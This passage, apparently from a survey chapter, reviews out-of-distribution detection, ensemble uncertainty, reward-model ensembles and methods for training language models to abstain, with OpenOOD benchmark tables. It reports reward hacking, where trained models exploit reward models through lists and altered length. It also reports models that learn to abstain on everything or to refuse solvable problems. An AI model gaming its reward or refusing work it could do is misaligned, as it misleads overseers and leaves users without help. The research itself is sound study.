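where $v_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that Σ gives in any direction. If μ has length 2, the limit is 96% for $v_{\min}$ = 1 and 58% for $v_{\min}$ = 100. The theorem thus rules out complete certainty but does not by itself ensure low confidence. A larger variance lowers confidence on familiar inputs too, so the team tuned it using noise images as stand-in outliers.

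The proof covers two classes, and the experiments extended the method to more than two. In the last row for each training set, the inputs are random noise multiplied by 2,000.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, Bayesian last layer | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 74.5% | 57.4% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
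| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 98.7% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 100.0% |
| MNIST digits | Letters | 82.3% | 70.2% | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| MNIST digits | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.6% |

On scaled noise, the method works as intended for CIFAR-10 but fails for MNIST, where treating all layers as uncertain raised AUROC to 97.3%. On ordinary images, confidence dropped a lot, but AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose by less than a point. Confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%, so much of the change was a general drop in confidence that barely affected how the images ranked by confidence.

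### Uncertainty that stops growing

Ulmer and Cinà (2021) prove in *Know Your Limits* that disagreement among the members of an ensemble of ReLU classifiers eventually levels off as an input moves away from the training data. In their proof, one input value grows, such as a single measurement in a patient's record, while the others stay fixed. Each member eventually reaches a last linear region, as in the ReLU theorem, and its class probabilities settle at fixed values. Any score computed from those probabilities therefore settles too, including the ensemble's confidence, entropy and epistemic uncertainty. The proof requires that the changing input affect every logit in each member's last region.

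Far from the training data, the group's uncertainty settles at a fixed level, which can be high. Each member usually becomes certain of one class, so the average confidence of three members stays at 33% if they all predict different classes and at 100% if they all predict the same one. A detector can flag the input in the first case but not the second. The theorem shows that uncertainty eventually stops increasing with distance. The stronger conclusion, that these methods cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, depends on how often the members agree.

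In plots for the two-moons data, Ulmer and Cinà found large open-ended areas of constant certainty for a single network, for Monte Carlo dropout and for a plain ensemble. The areas were less apparent for an *anchored* ensemble, which pulls each member's weights towards its own set of random values. They suggest this is because its training encourages the members to differ. Anchoring did little for Osband's agents, so its value seems to depend on the task.

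The theorem also helps explain the results for scaled noise. With ten classes, Kristiadi and colleagues averaged the predictions from 100 random draws of the last layer, each of which gives a ReLU classifier. If every draw is certain of one class, a confidence of 17.4% means that about 17 of the 100 draws chose the leading class, and the 99.9% for MNIST means that nearly all of them did.

### More data, less disagreement

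Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate, and Shen and colleagues faulted evidential networks because the networks' epistemic uncertainty did not. Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is a poor OOD detector because it shrinks in this way. With unlimited ID data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters and has no epistemic uncertainty left, even though its inputs can still include kinds of object that were absent from that data.

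In one demonstration, a Bayesian last layer sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. With more training images, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary last layer. If the variance along a direction in feature space starts at 1 and each training example adds 0.1 to its reciprocal, ten examples reduce the variance to 0.5 and 10,000 reduce it to 0.001. The model then assigns almost no epistemic uncertainty to an unfamiliar image whose features lie along that direction.

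The experiment fixes the features and trains only a small linear layer, which enough data can determine completely. A whole network can fit the same data in more ways. If colour and shape always match in the training data, no amount of such data can determine which of them defines the class, so a suitably diverse ensemble could keep disagreeing about a digit in the wrong colour. How far disagreement fades in practice therefore depends on how much the functions that fit the ID data differ on other inputs, and on whether the ensemble members learn different ones.

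A defender of epistemic uncertainty can also reply that the problem lies in how the estimate is used, not in the estimate itself. The estimate measures uncertainty about which of the known labels is right. If a vast training set leaves no doubt that the best three-way classifier would call a cat a dog, then the estimate should be near zero. Li and colleagues make much the same distinction themselves, as in their objection to OE. Even with a correct estimate, though, a system that must reject the cat still needs another signal.

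### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face a version of this problem in which training produces the unfamiliar inputs. A *reward model* learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores, or generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, the selected responses drift away from those that people judged and towards any kind that the reward model scores too highly, a problem called reward hacking.

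Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times into a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate at predicting held-out human choices. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, which makes them a less useful ensemble.

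The team then used groups of five reward models to choose among generated summaries of Reddit posts. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same human choices. It scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model chose, 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared one pretraining run, and 90% when they came from five different runs. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement generally worked no better than taking the mean score. When the team trained language models on the scores, a separate language model acting as judge detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, perhaps because the larger reward model shared some of the ensemble's errors.

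Some exploits survived because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. About 8% of the assistant responses that people had judged were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's responses were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way, much as the plain ensembles did on digits far from the class boundary.

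*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as independently drawn reward models are added to an ensemble, the language model trained on their mean score approaches the one that would be trained on their expected score. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for n reward models. If the expected score equals the true reward, the errors average out, but any bias that the reward models share remains. Suppose each reward model overrates a certain kind of response by 1 point on average, with an independent error of typical size 2. The typical total error is then 2.2 points for one model, 1.3 for five and 1.02 for a hundred.

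Strong optimisation magnifies the remaining shared bias. Training usually includes a penalty of weight λ for moving away from the original language model. In the ideal solution, overrating a response by 1 point multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored one by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is 2.7 for λ = 1 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles, and their theorem does not indicate how large the shared bias is in real reward models.

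## Language models trained to say they do not know

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax divides the probability among the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The classes are tokens rather than answers, so confidence in the next token is only a rough guide to confidence in a fact. A model asked for the capital of Australia may split its probability between "Canberra" and "The" (as in "The capital is Canberra"), although both lead to the same answer. A model may also be almost certain of the second half of a wrong name once it has written the first half.

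A language model's training text is so vast that few questions look unlike it. A question about someone's birthplace has the same form whether the person is a famous queen or a village doctor. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) instead defines unfamiliarity by what the model knows. A question is unfamiliar if it resembles other questions in style but needs knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. For short factual questions, the paper measures this by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones.

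A question that is unfamiliar to a model usually has a right answer, and the model may guess it. Other questions have no right answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. A model should decline both kinds, but for different reasons, so learning to decline one may not help it decline the other.

A model can express its uncertainty in words, as a stated probability, or with a special token. Each has its own training designs.

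### Labelling what a model gets wrong

R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *R-Tuning*, teaches a model to express uncertainty in words. (A different Zhang led the work on OpenOOD v1.5.) It has three steps:

1. Ask the pretrained model every question in the training set.
2. Add "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model got the question right, and "I am unsure" to the correct answer if it did not.
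3. Fine-tune the model on these texts with ordinary cross-entropy.

A variant sorts the questions without needing their correct answers. It samples ten replies to each question and marks as unsure the half of the questions whose replies vary most.

Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's answers by confidence and computed the average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. They tested on subjects missing from the fine-tuning data. With LLaMA-13B, the largest model, R-Tuning scored 77.3% on a set of simple facts, compared with 64.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the scores were 77.4% and 67.4%. The smaller models gained less or did worse. On the same set of facts, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6% with R-Tuning and 78.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

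R-Tuning also led models to refuse between 87% and 99% of questions that made no sense or mentioned invented concepts. Models with ordinary fine-tuning refused between 1% and 35%, although their prompt explicitly allowed refusal. So refusal learned on questions the model got wrong extended to questions with no answer. But these test sets contained only questions that should be refused, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

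### Where the answers to unfamiliar questions come from

Kang's earlier study of image and text networks found that their predictions drift towards the best constant answer for the training data. In a fine-tuned language model, Kang and colleagues argue, the constant depends only on the *unfamiliar* fine-tuning examples:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

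Here $s_i$ is the label or reward attached to example i. On familiar examples, the pretrained model already links the question to its answer, so fine-tuning can easily fit them. On unfamiliar examples it has no such link, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn what kind of answer these examples tend to have. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess".

They tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing only the labels of the unfamiliar examples. In one experiment on MMLU, the correct options for familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. When the labels for both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly, the predictions approached 25% for each letter.

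With TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they compared three ways of labelling:

- When every example had its true answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- When the unfamiliar examples had the label "I don't know", it increasingly gave that reply instead.
- When the same number of "I don't know" labels did not depend on familiarity, the model's use of the phrase did not depend on it either.

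The third case shows that such labels must be on the right examples, however many there are. Developers therefore have to relabel the data for each model, because a question unfamiliar to one may be familiar to another. The test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so these experiments do not show what happens with a new kind of question.

Reward models showed the same effect. They overrated unfamiliar responses when all the unfamiliar examples in training were correct, and underrated them when all were incorrect. Overrating does more harm, since a language model can learn to exploit it. Kang and colleagues therefore trained "conservative" reward models that avoid high scores on unfamiliar inputs, and language models trained on those scores wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries. Unlike an ensemble, this method controls the direction of the reward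 model's errors.

### A token that receives probability

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token meaning "I don't know" to the vocabulary. It resembles a reject class, but its training examples are the model's own mistakes on ordinary text, not outliers. Whenever the model's most likely token is wrong, training moves a share s of the target from the correct token to the new one:

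$$s = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10% and the leading token 50%, s is 0.4, so the target is 0.6 for the correct token and 0.4 for the "I don't know" token. When the model's leading token is correct, s is zero and an extra penalty, $-\log(1-p_{\text{IDK}})$, pushes down the probability of "I don't know".

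The share s can never exceed half, so no single example gives the new token a higher target than the correct one. Averaged over many examples, though, the new token can have the highest target. Suppose a model gives one name 20% and eighty other names 1% each, and these figures match how often each is correct. In the 80% of cases where the leading name is wrong, s is 0.475, so the average target is 38% for "I don't know" and 20% for the leading name. With the extra penalty and these starting values of s, the best prediction would be about 32% and 22%, respectively.

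Cohen and colleagues continued pretraining Mistral-7B with this loss on a billion tokens of general text, then asked it to complete factual sentences. In the table, the semantic entropy method samples several answers, groups them by meaning and abstains unless more than half agree. The confidence threshold method uses the probability of the first token.

| Method | TriviaQA: right, of those answered | TriviaQA: right, of all | PopQA: right, of those answered | PopQA: right, of all |
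|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Confidence threshold | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| "I don't know" token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the model declined to answer about 28% of questions and lost no correct answers overall. On PopQA, it lost more than 40% of its correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as small. Semantic entropy performed almost as well on TriviaQA without retraining, but it requires generating several answers to each question.

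The loss was also unstable. Without the limit on s and the extra penalty, the model learned to predict "I don't know" almost everywhere. Even with both, training failed for the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters. They initially assigned the new token a probability so small that it rounded to zero, which made the loss enormous. The token is also awkward in longer texts, where the model is bound to be uncertain about some word. When Cohen and colleagues tested summarisation, they ignored the token, and quality fell only slightly.

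### Rewards for not guessing

Reinforcement learning trains a model on a score for each finished response. In the usual version for mathematics and programming, a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Any guess with some chance of being right is then better than abstaining. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, subtract λ for a wrong answer and still give 0 for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

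$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 80% for λ = 4 and 91% for λ = 10. Kang and colleagues used rewards of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the threshold was 60%. Their model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When the reward for abstaining was also −3, it learned to guess.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition-style mathematics problems, each with a different penalty. The last two columns give scores per 100 problems. Each right answer adds 1 point, and each wrong answer subtracts 1 point in one column and 10 in the other.

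| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A small penalty nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered right answers by only one point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 3.5 points but right answers by almost 25. The larger penalty is worthwhile only where a mistake would be very harmful.

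The team also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, all of which have a solution. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, while the model abstained on 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. Many of these abstentions were unnecessary, since accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5% when the researchers gave the model the same puzzle again after each abstention.

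A reward can also encourage a model to state accurately how likely its answer is to be right. In RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, the model gives a probability q with its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and q. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The designer can then choose a threshold for q after training, instead of training a new model for each error penalty. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison, RLCR did as well as their method when errors were not penalised, but worse when they were.

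### When a model stops trying

With λ = 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model learned to abstain on everything. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% by step 300. This may be because, until a model can predict which puzzles it will solve, always abstaining is the better policy if its average chance of success is below the threshold. A model that always abstains then gets no practice at solving puzzles.

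Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this collapse in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. Their reward is 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, so attempting the task earns more on average only when the probability of success is above c. They prove that the usual training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability that the model does anything other than fall back. A model that abstains 99.9% of the time therefore gets almost no signal to abstain less. In a maze task with a small network, every fallback reward from 0.3 upwards led to this collapse, while 0.1 led to no fallback at all.

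Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each problem:

$$(1-c)\log p_{\text{success}} + c\,\log(1-p_{\text{error}})$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the best policy always includes some attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, the best policy under the plain reward is never to attempt it when q is below c. Under GracefulRL, the best share of attempts is $(1-c)/(1-q)$, capped at 1. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the model should attempt the problem 40% of the time. Under both rewards, the best policy is to always attempt the problem when q is above c, but below c GracefulRL makes attempts rarer instead of stopping them. The drawback is that the ideal policy still makes some errors on problems it can hardly ever solve.

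Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with five values of c at once, each with its own instruction. The instruction for c = 0 was to always attempt an answer, and the one for c = 0.8 was to avoid guessing. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the c = 0.8 instruction reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

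Every AIME problem has an answer, but these figures imply that the cautious model declined to answer at least 73% of them. Most of those refusals were sensible, because the model would have got the problem wrong. But it originally solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the 3.1-point drop represents at least about a seventh of those it could solve.

Some tasks may benefit from caution. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, training with a fallback reward of 0.5 lowered errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised success from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves led to positions that were easier to finish.

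### Whether the habit transfers

The usual reward on checkable answers appears to make models abstain less, even on tasks well beyond those used in training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. The team compared training stages using Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. The early stages, which use example responses and human preferences, mostly raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, but the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered it.

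The team also compared two models fine-tuned for long reasoning with the models they were built from. Abstention dropped by 24% on average, even on mathematics questions, where accuracy had improved. The reasoning often included doubt about a missing detail, but the final answer was still definite. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the result is what one would expect from a reward with λ = 0.

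Including unanswerable questions in the training does not guarantee that a model will learn to abstain. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about who held a position or relationship at a given time, some of which have no answer. They trained it first on worked examples of reasoning, then with reinforcement learning. The model gave the exact answer more often than GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. It also got better at abstaining on the easier questions, but it almost stopped abstaining on the harder ones.

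They then tested abstention on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, 1,531 of which had no answer. Before training, the model declined 1,266 of these and wrongly declined 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier time questions, it declined only 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones. The model had learned to answer, and this transferred much better than abstention did. Fine-tuning on example answers alone was less damaging, and it raised the correct refusals of a larger 7B model from 193 to 1,062.

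The reward probably explains much of this. A right answer earned up to 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and a wrong answer was not penalized. Abstaining therefore earns more on average only if the chance that the question is unanswerable is more than twice the chance of answering correctly. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, so for a typical question, a 7% chance of being right was enough to make guessing the better choice. When Zhou and colleagues raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the model learned to abstain on everything.

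Arora and colleagues had better results on AbstentionBench with a model trained only on mathematics. They measured F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. F1 rose from 0.472 with the instruction for c = 0.2 to 0.677 with the instruction for c = 0.8. A standard version of the same model scored 0.590. Some of the rise may come from the wording of the instructions, since Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention by changing a model's instructions.

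In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test of transfer, checking whether Qwen3-14B's answers met thresholds it had not trained on. For a threshold τ, a right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ, and abstaining 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeded τ. They trained the model by reinforcement learning with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and used 65% and 85% in the main tests.

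They also tried leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was right. They trained the selector on 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions and calibrated its probabilities on another 500 questions. They compared it with a filter based on asking the original model whether its answer was true, calibrated in the same way. Neither method was calibrated on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

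| Test set | Threshold | Original filter: answered | Original filter: right, of those | Selector: answered | Selector: right, of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 40.2% | 77.0% | about 41% | 83.8% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 0.1% | 2 of 2 | 20.9% | 88.7% |
| NQ-Open | 65% | 21.2% | 36.8% | 14.7% | 54.3% |
| NQ-Open | 85% | 0.2% | 0 of 1 | 4.3% | 66.2% |

On TriviaQA, the selector met both thresholds. Averaged over the two, it answered 30.9% of the questions, up from 20.2%, and its error rate was 14.5%, down from 23.0%. On NQ-Open, it missed both thresholds, and abstaining on every question would have scored better. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 78.7%, but its probabilities were too high. Automatic grading may explain part of the shortfall, because it rejects answers that do not match a listed form. After a partial review by hand,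 the score was still slightly below zero, but its uncertainty range included positive values.

The selector also withheld many of the model's right answers. Based on the answers shown by a less strict filter, at least 45% of the model's TriviaQA answers were right, but the selector showed right answers to only about 26% of the questions.

The tests of reinforcement learning were inconclusive. Results varied widely among the three runs of each design, and no design change gave a reliable gain. One obstacle is that training compares the reward for each response with the average reward for several responses to the same question. If the model answers every time, the threshold τ lowers all the rewards equally and the comparison stays the same. The model can therefore learn what τ means only from questions that it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains from answering.

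### How recent models behave

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined parts of real names and technical terms into 62,411 concepts that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and tested 23 models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest, failed to abstain in only 6% of cases when asked whether an invented term existed, but in 42% when asked what the term meant. The rates for Gemini 3.5 Flash were 7% and 37%. The models could evidently often recognise an invented term, but they were much less likely to do so when the question assumed it existed.

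Jung and Gonen also asked some of the models about common real concepts. The small models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their advantage came from a general reluctance to answer. The models could not use web search, which often helps a model notice that a term has no source.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes how the company tested the model, compares it with Mythos 5 on factual questions without web search. The newer model abstained less often and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones (λ = 1), slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right. A larger penalty for wrong answers would widen the older model's lead. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 makes up facts markedly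 less than Sonnet 4.6.

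## How the designs compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the image results so far come from the papers that introduced each method, and each team chose its own networks, outliers and test images. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, runs about 40 methods under one protocol. Some of the published gains remain under that protocol, but others shrink or turn into losses.

### The OpenOOD protocol

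The benchmark has four ID datasets, including the standard ImageNet with 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1K) and a 200-class subset of it (ImageNet-200).

| ID data | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
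| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | none |

SSB-hard contains photographs from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO is a smaller set that researchers checked by hand. ImageNet-800 consists of the 800 ImageNet-1K classes not in ImageNet-200.

The training outliers, the OOD tuning images and the OOD test images must not share any categories. In the first version of OpenOOD, the categories of training and test outliers overlapped, which made the task close to ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues built TIN-597 from the 800 ImageNet classes missing from Tiny ImageNet, after removing 203 related to CIFAR. They also left out the resized LSUN scenes used in many papers, including the LogitNorm paper, because obvious artefacts make those images trivial to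 detect.

The rule applies only to categories, not to image sources. TIN-597 and the Tiny ImageNet test images are both shrunken ImageNet photographs, so a network trained with TIN-597 as outliers may recognise the test images partly by their look. The ImageNet-200 outliers come from the same source as the ID data, which removes that cue.

### Gains that shrink or reverse

For the three smaller datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the data and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD data and accuracy on ID test images, all in percent. The ordinary network uses softmax confidence (MSP) as its score.

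| Training | CIFAR-10 near | far | accuracy | CIFAR-100 near | far | accuracy | ImageNet-200 near | far | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 86.4 |
| Outlier Exposure (OE) | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 89.0 | 85.8 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 76.3 | 82.7 | 93.0 | 86.0 |
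| VOS | 87.7 | 90.8 | 94.3 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 91.0 | 86.2 |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.1 | 95.5 | 94.7 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| Confidence branch (DeVries and Taylor) | 89.8 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 90.4 | 85.9 |

OE had the best near-OOD score on all three datasets, but on ImageNet-200 it gained only 1.5 points on near-OOD data and lost 1.1 on far-OOD data. Its eight-point gain on CIFAR-100 probably comes mostly from one test set, Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. The other near-OOD set is CIFAR-10, and Hendrycks's and Rashid's teams both found that OE hardly helps a CIFAR-100 network reject CIFAR-10 photographs. If AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 80% here too, AUROC on Tiny ImageNet must have been about 97%. MixOE, which blends outliers with familiar images, did worse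 than plain OE in all six comparisons.

LogitNorm, Generalized ODIN and the confidence branch all improved OOD detection on CIFAR-10, but each did worse than the ordinary network on at least one other dataset. LogitNorm and Generalized ODIN improved far-OOD detection on every dataset but worsened near-OOD detection outside CIFAR-10. Generalized ODIN scored six points below the ordinary network on near-OOD detection on ImageNet-200, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nearly three points. The confidence branch scored almost nine points below the ordinary network on CIFAR-100, in both near- and far-OOD detection.

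The advantage of VOS depends on the baseline. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, it beat softmax confidence by 3.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also scored ordinary networks by their energy, without retraining, and VOS beat that baseline by only 1.6 points on the same data. In the other five comparisons, VOS was within 0.4 points of the energy baseline. The outliers that VOS generates seem to have added little beyond what changing the score achieves.

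No method did best across the whole benchmark. Two designs outside the table each had the best far-OOD score of any method on one dataset, but a lower near-OOD score than the ordinary network. NPOS scored 94.5% on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200 and 79.4% on near-OOD data. RotPred gives the network a second task, predicting how far an image has been rotated, and uses the outputs of both tasks for detection. It scored 88.4% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, and its near-OOD score was four points below the ordinary network's.

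### What is missing at the largest scale

Zhang and colleagues report no ImageNet-1K results for OE or any other method that trains on outliers. They explain that outliers that don't overlap with the test categories are hard to find when 1,000 classes are already taken, and that no such method had yet shown success on this dataset. They also left out VOS and NPOS because these needed more computation than the team had. Shen's team, and Li and Zhang, have published ImageNet results for OE and VOS, but in their own comparisons outside the shared benchmark.

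Among the methods that ran, post-hoc detectors on an ordinary network scored highest. The best was ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. It scored 78.2% on near-OOD data and 95.7% on far-OOD data, while LogitNorm, a training method, scored 74.6% and 91.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training methods may need larger models or longer training. Where no official network was available, they fine-tuned an already trained one for 30 passes through the data, which may not show how well a method works when used from the start of training.

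Combining the two approaches worked better. ASH reached 82.2% on near-OOD data with a network trained with AugMix, four points more than with the ordinary network. But a training method can also make a detector less accurate. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup raised the near-OOD score of softmax confidence from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered that of ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%. Krumpl and colleagues measured similar conflicts between training recipes and detectors.

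The public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers six tests, and its latest announcement is from June 2023. In June 2026, the *OpenOOD* code repository still listed v1.5 as the latest release. The repository had added several newer training methods, such as T2FNorm, but only four that train on extra data. Its list includes neither the distance-aware designs (DUQ, SNGP and DDU) nor the evidential networks, so the ranking omits a large share of the field's designs.

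### When shifted images count as familiar

In the standard test, every ID image comes from the same source as the training data. The *full-spectrum* test adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID side, taken from ImageNet-C (photographs with corruptions such as blur), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs). The OOD sets stay the same, so a good detector has to accept a painting of a known animal and reject a photograph of an unknown one.

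For softmax confidence on ImageNet-1K, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD data and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD data. Most methods lost more than ten points on near-OOD data. Even these figures flatter the detectors, because the ID side still includes 45,000 ordinary images next to about 50,000 shifted ones. The AUROC on the mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs on the two groups. If a is the AUROC on the shifted images alone,

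$$\frac{45 \times 76.0 + 50\,a}{95} = 60.8$$

which gives a value for a of about 47%. The network was therefore slightly more likely to be confident about an unknown object than about a known one in a new condition.

MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. AugMix helped again, and combined with SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, it reached 69.7% on near-OOD data, the best result in this test.

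It is debatable whether a detector should accept all these images. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as familiar, and they argue that a system gains nothing from recognising shifted images if it then refuses to answer. But the ordinary network's accuracy was only 54.4% on the mixture, compared with 76.2% on ordinary images. This implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images alone, so a system that accepted all of them would mislabel most of them.

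By contrast, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* rewards a detector for flagging ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. A standard network separated ImageNet-R from ordinary ImageNet images with an AUROC of 86.7%, while a network trained with OE on scenes from the Places dataset scored 80.5%. The lower score counts against OE in this paper but would count in its favour in a full-spectrum test.

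The paper also proposes a measure meant to settle the conflict, *outlier-aware accuracy*. It counts an accepted image as correct if the network labels it correctly, and a rejected image as correct if the network would have mislabelled it. With softmax confidence as the score, the ordinary network averaged 66.1% over all thresholds and an OE network averaged 62.3%. The average includes many thresholds that nobody would use, but the measure at least takes into account whether each rejection was sensible.

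### Held-out classes and the choice of outliers

*Open-set recognition* has the same goal as OOD detection but is usually tested by holding out some classes of a dataset, so known and unknown images differ in little except the object they show. The paper reports both kinds of test on the same training methods. It includes results for OE with two outlier collections, the cleaned set of 300,000 tiny images and YFCC-15M, which contains 15 million photographs from Flickr. The scores are AUROC, computed from softmax confidence.

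| Training | CIFAR-10 vs six other datasets | Six CIFAR-10 classes vs the other four | Four CIFAR-10 classes vs 50 from CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 91.8% | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| OE, tiny images | 98.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% | 78.7% |
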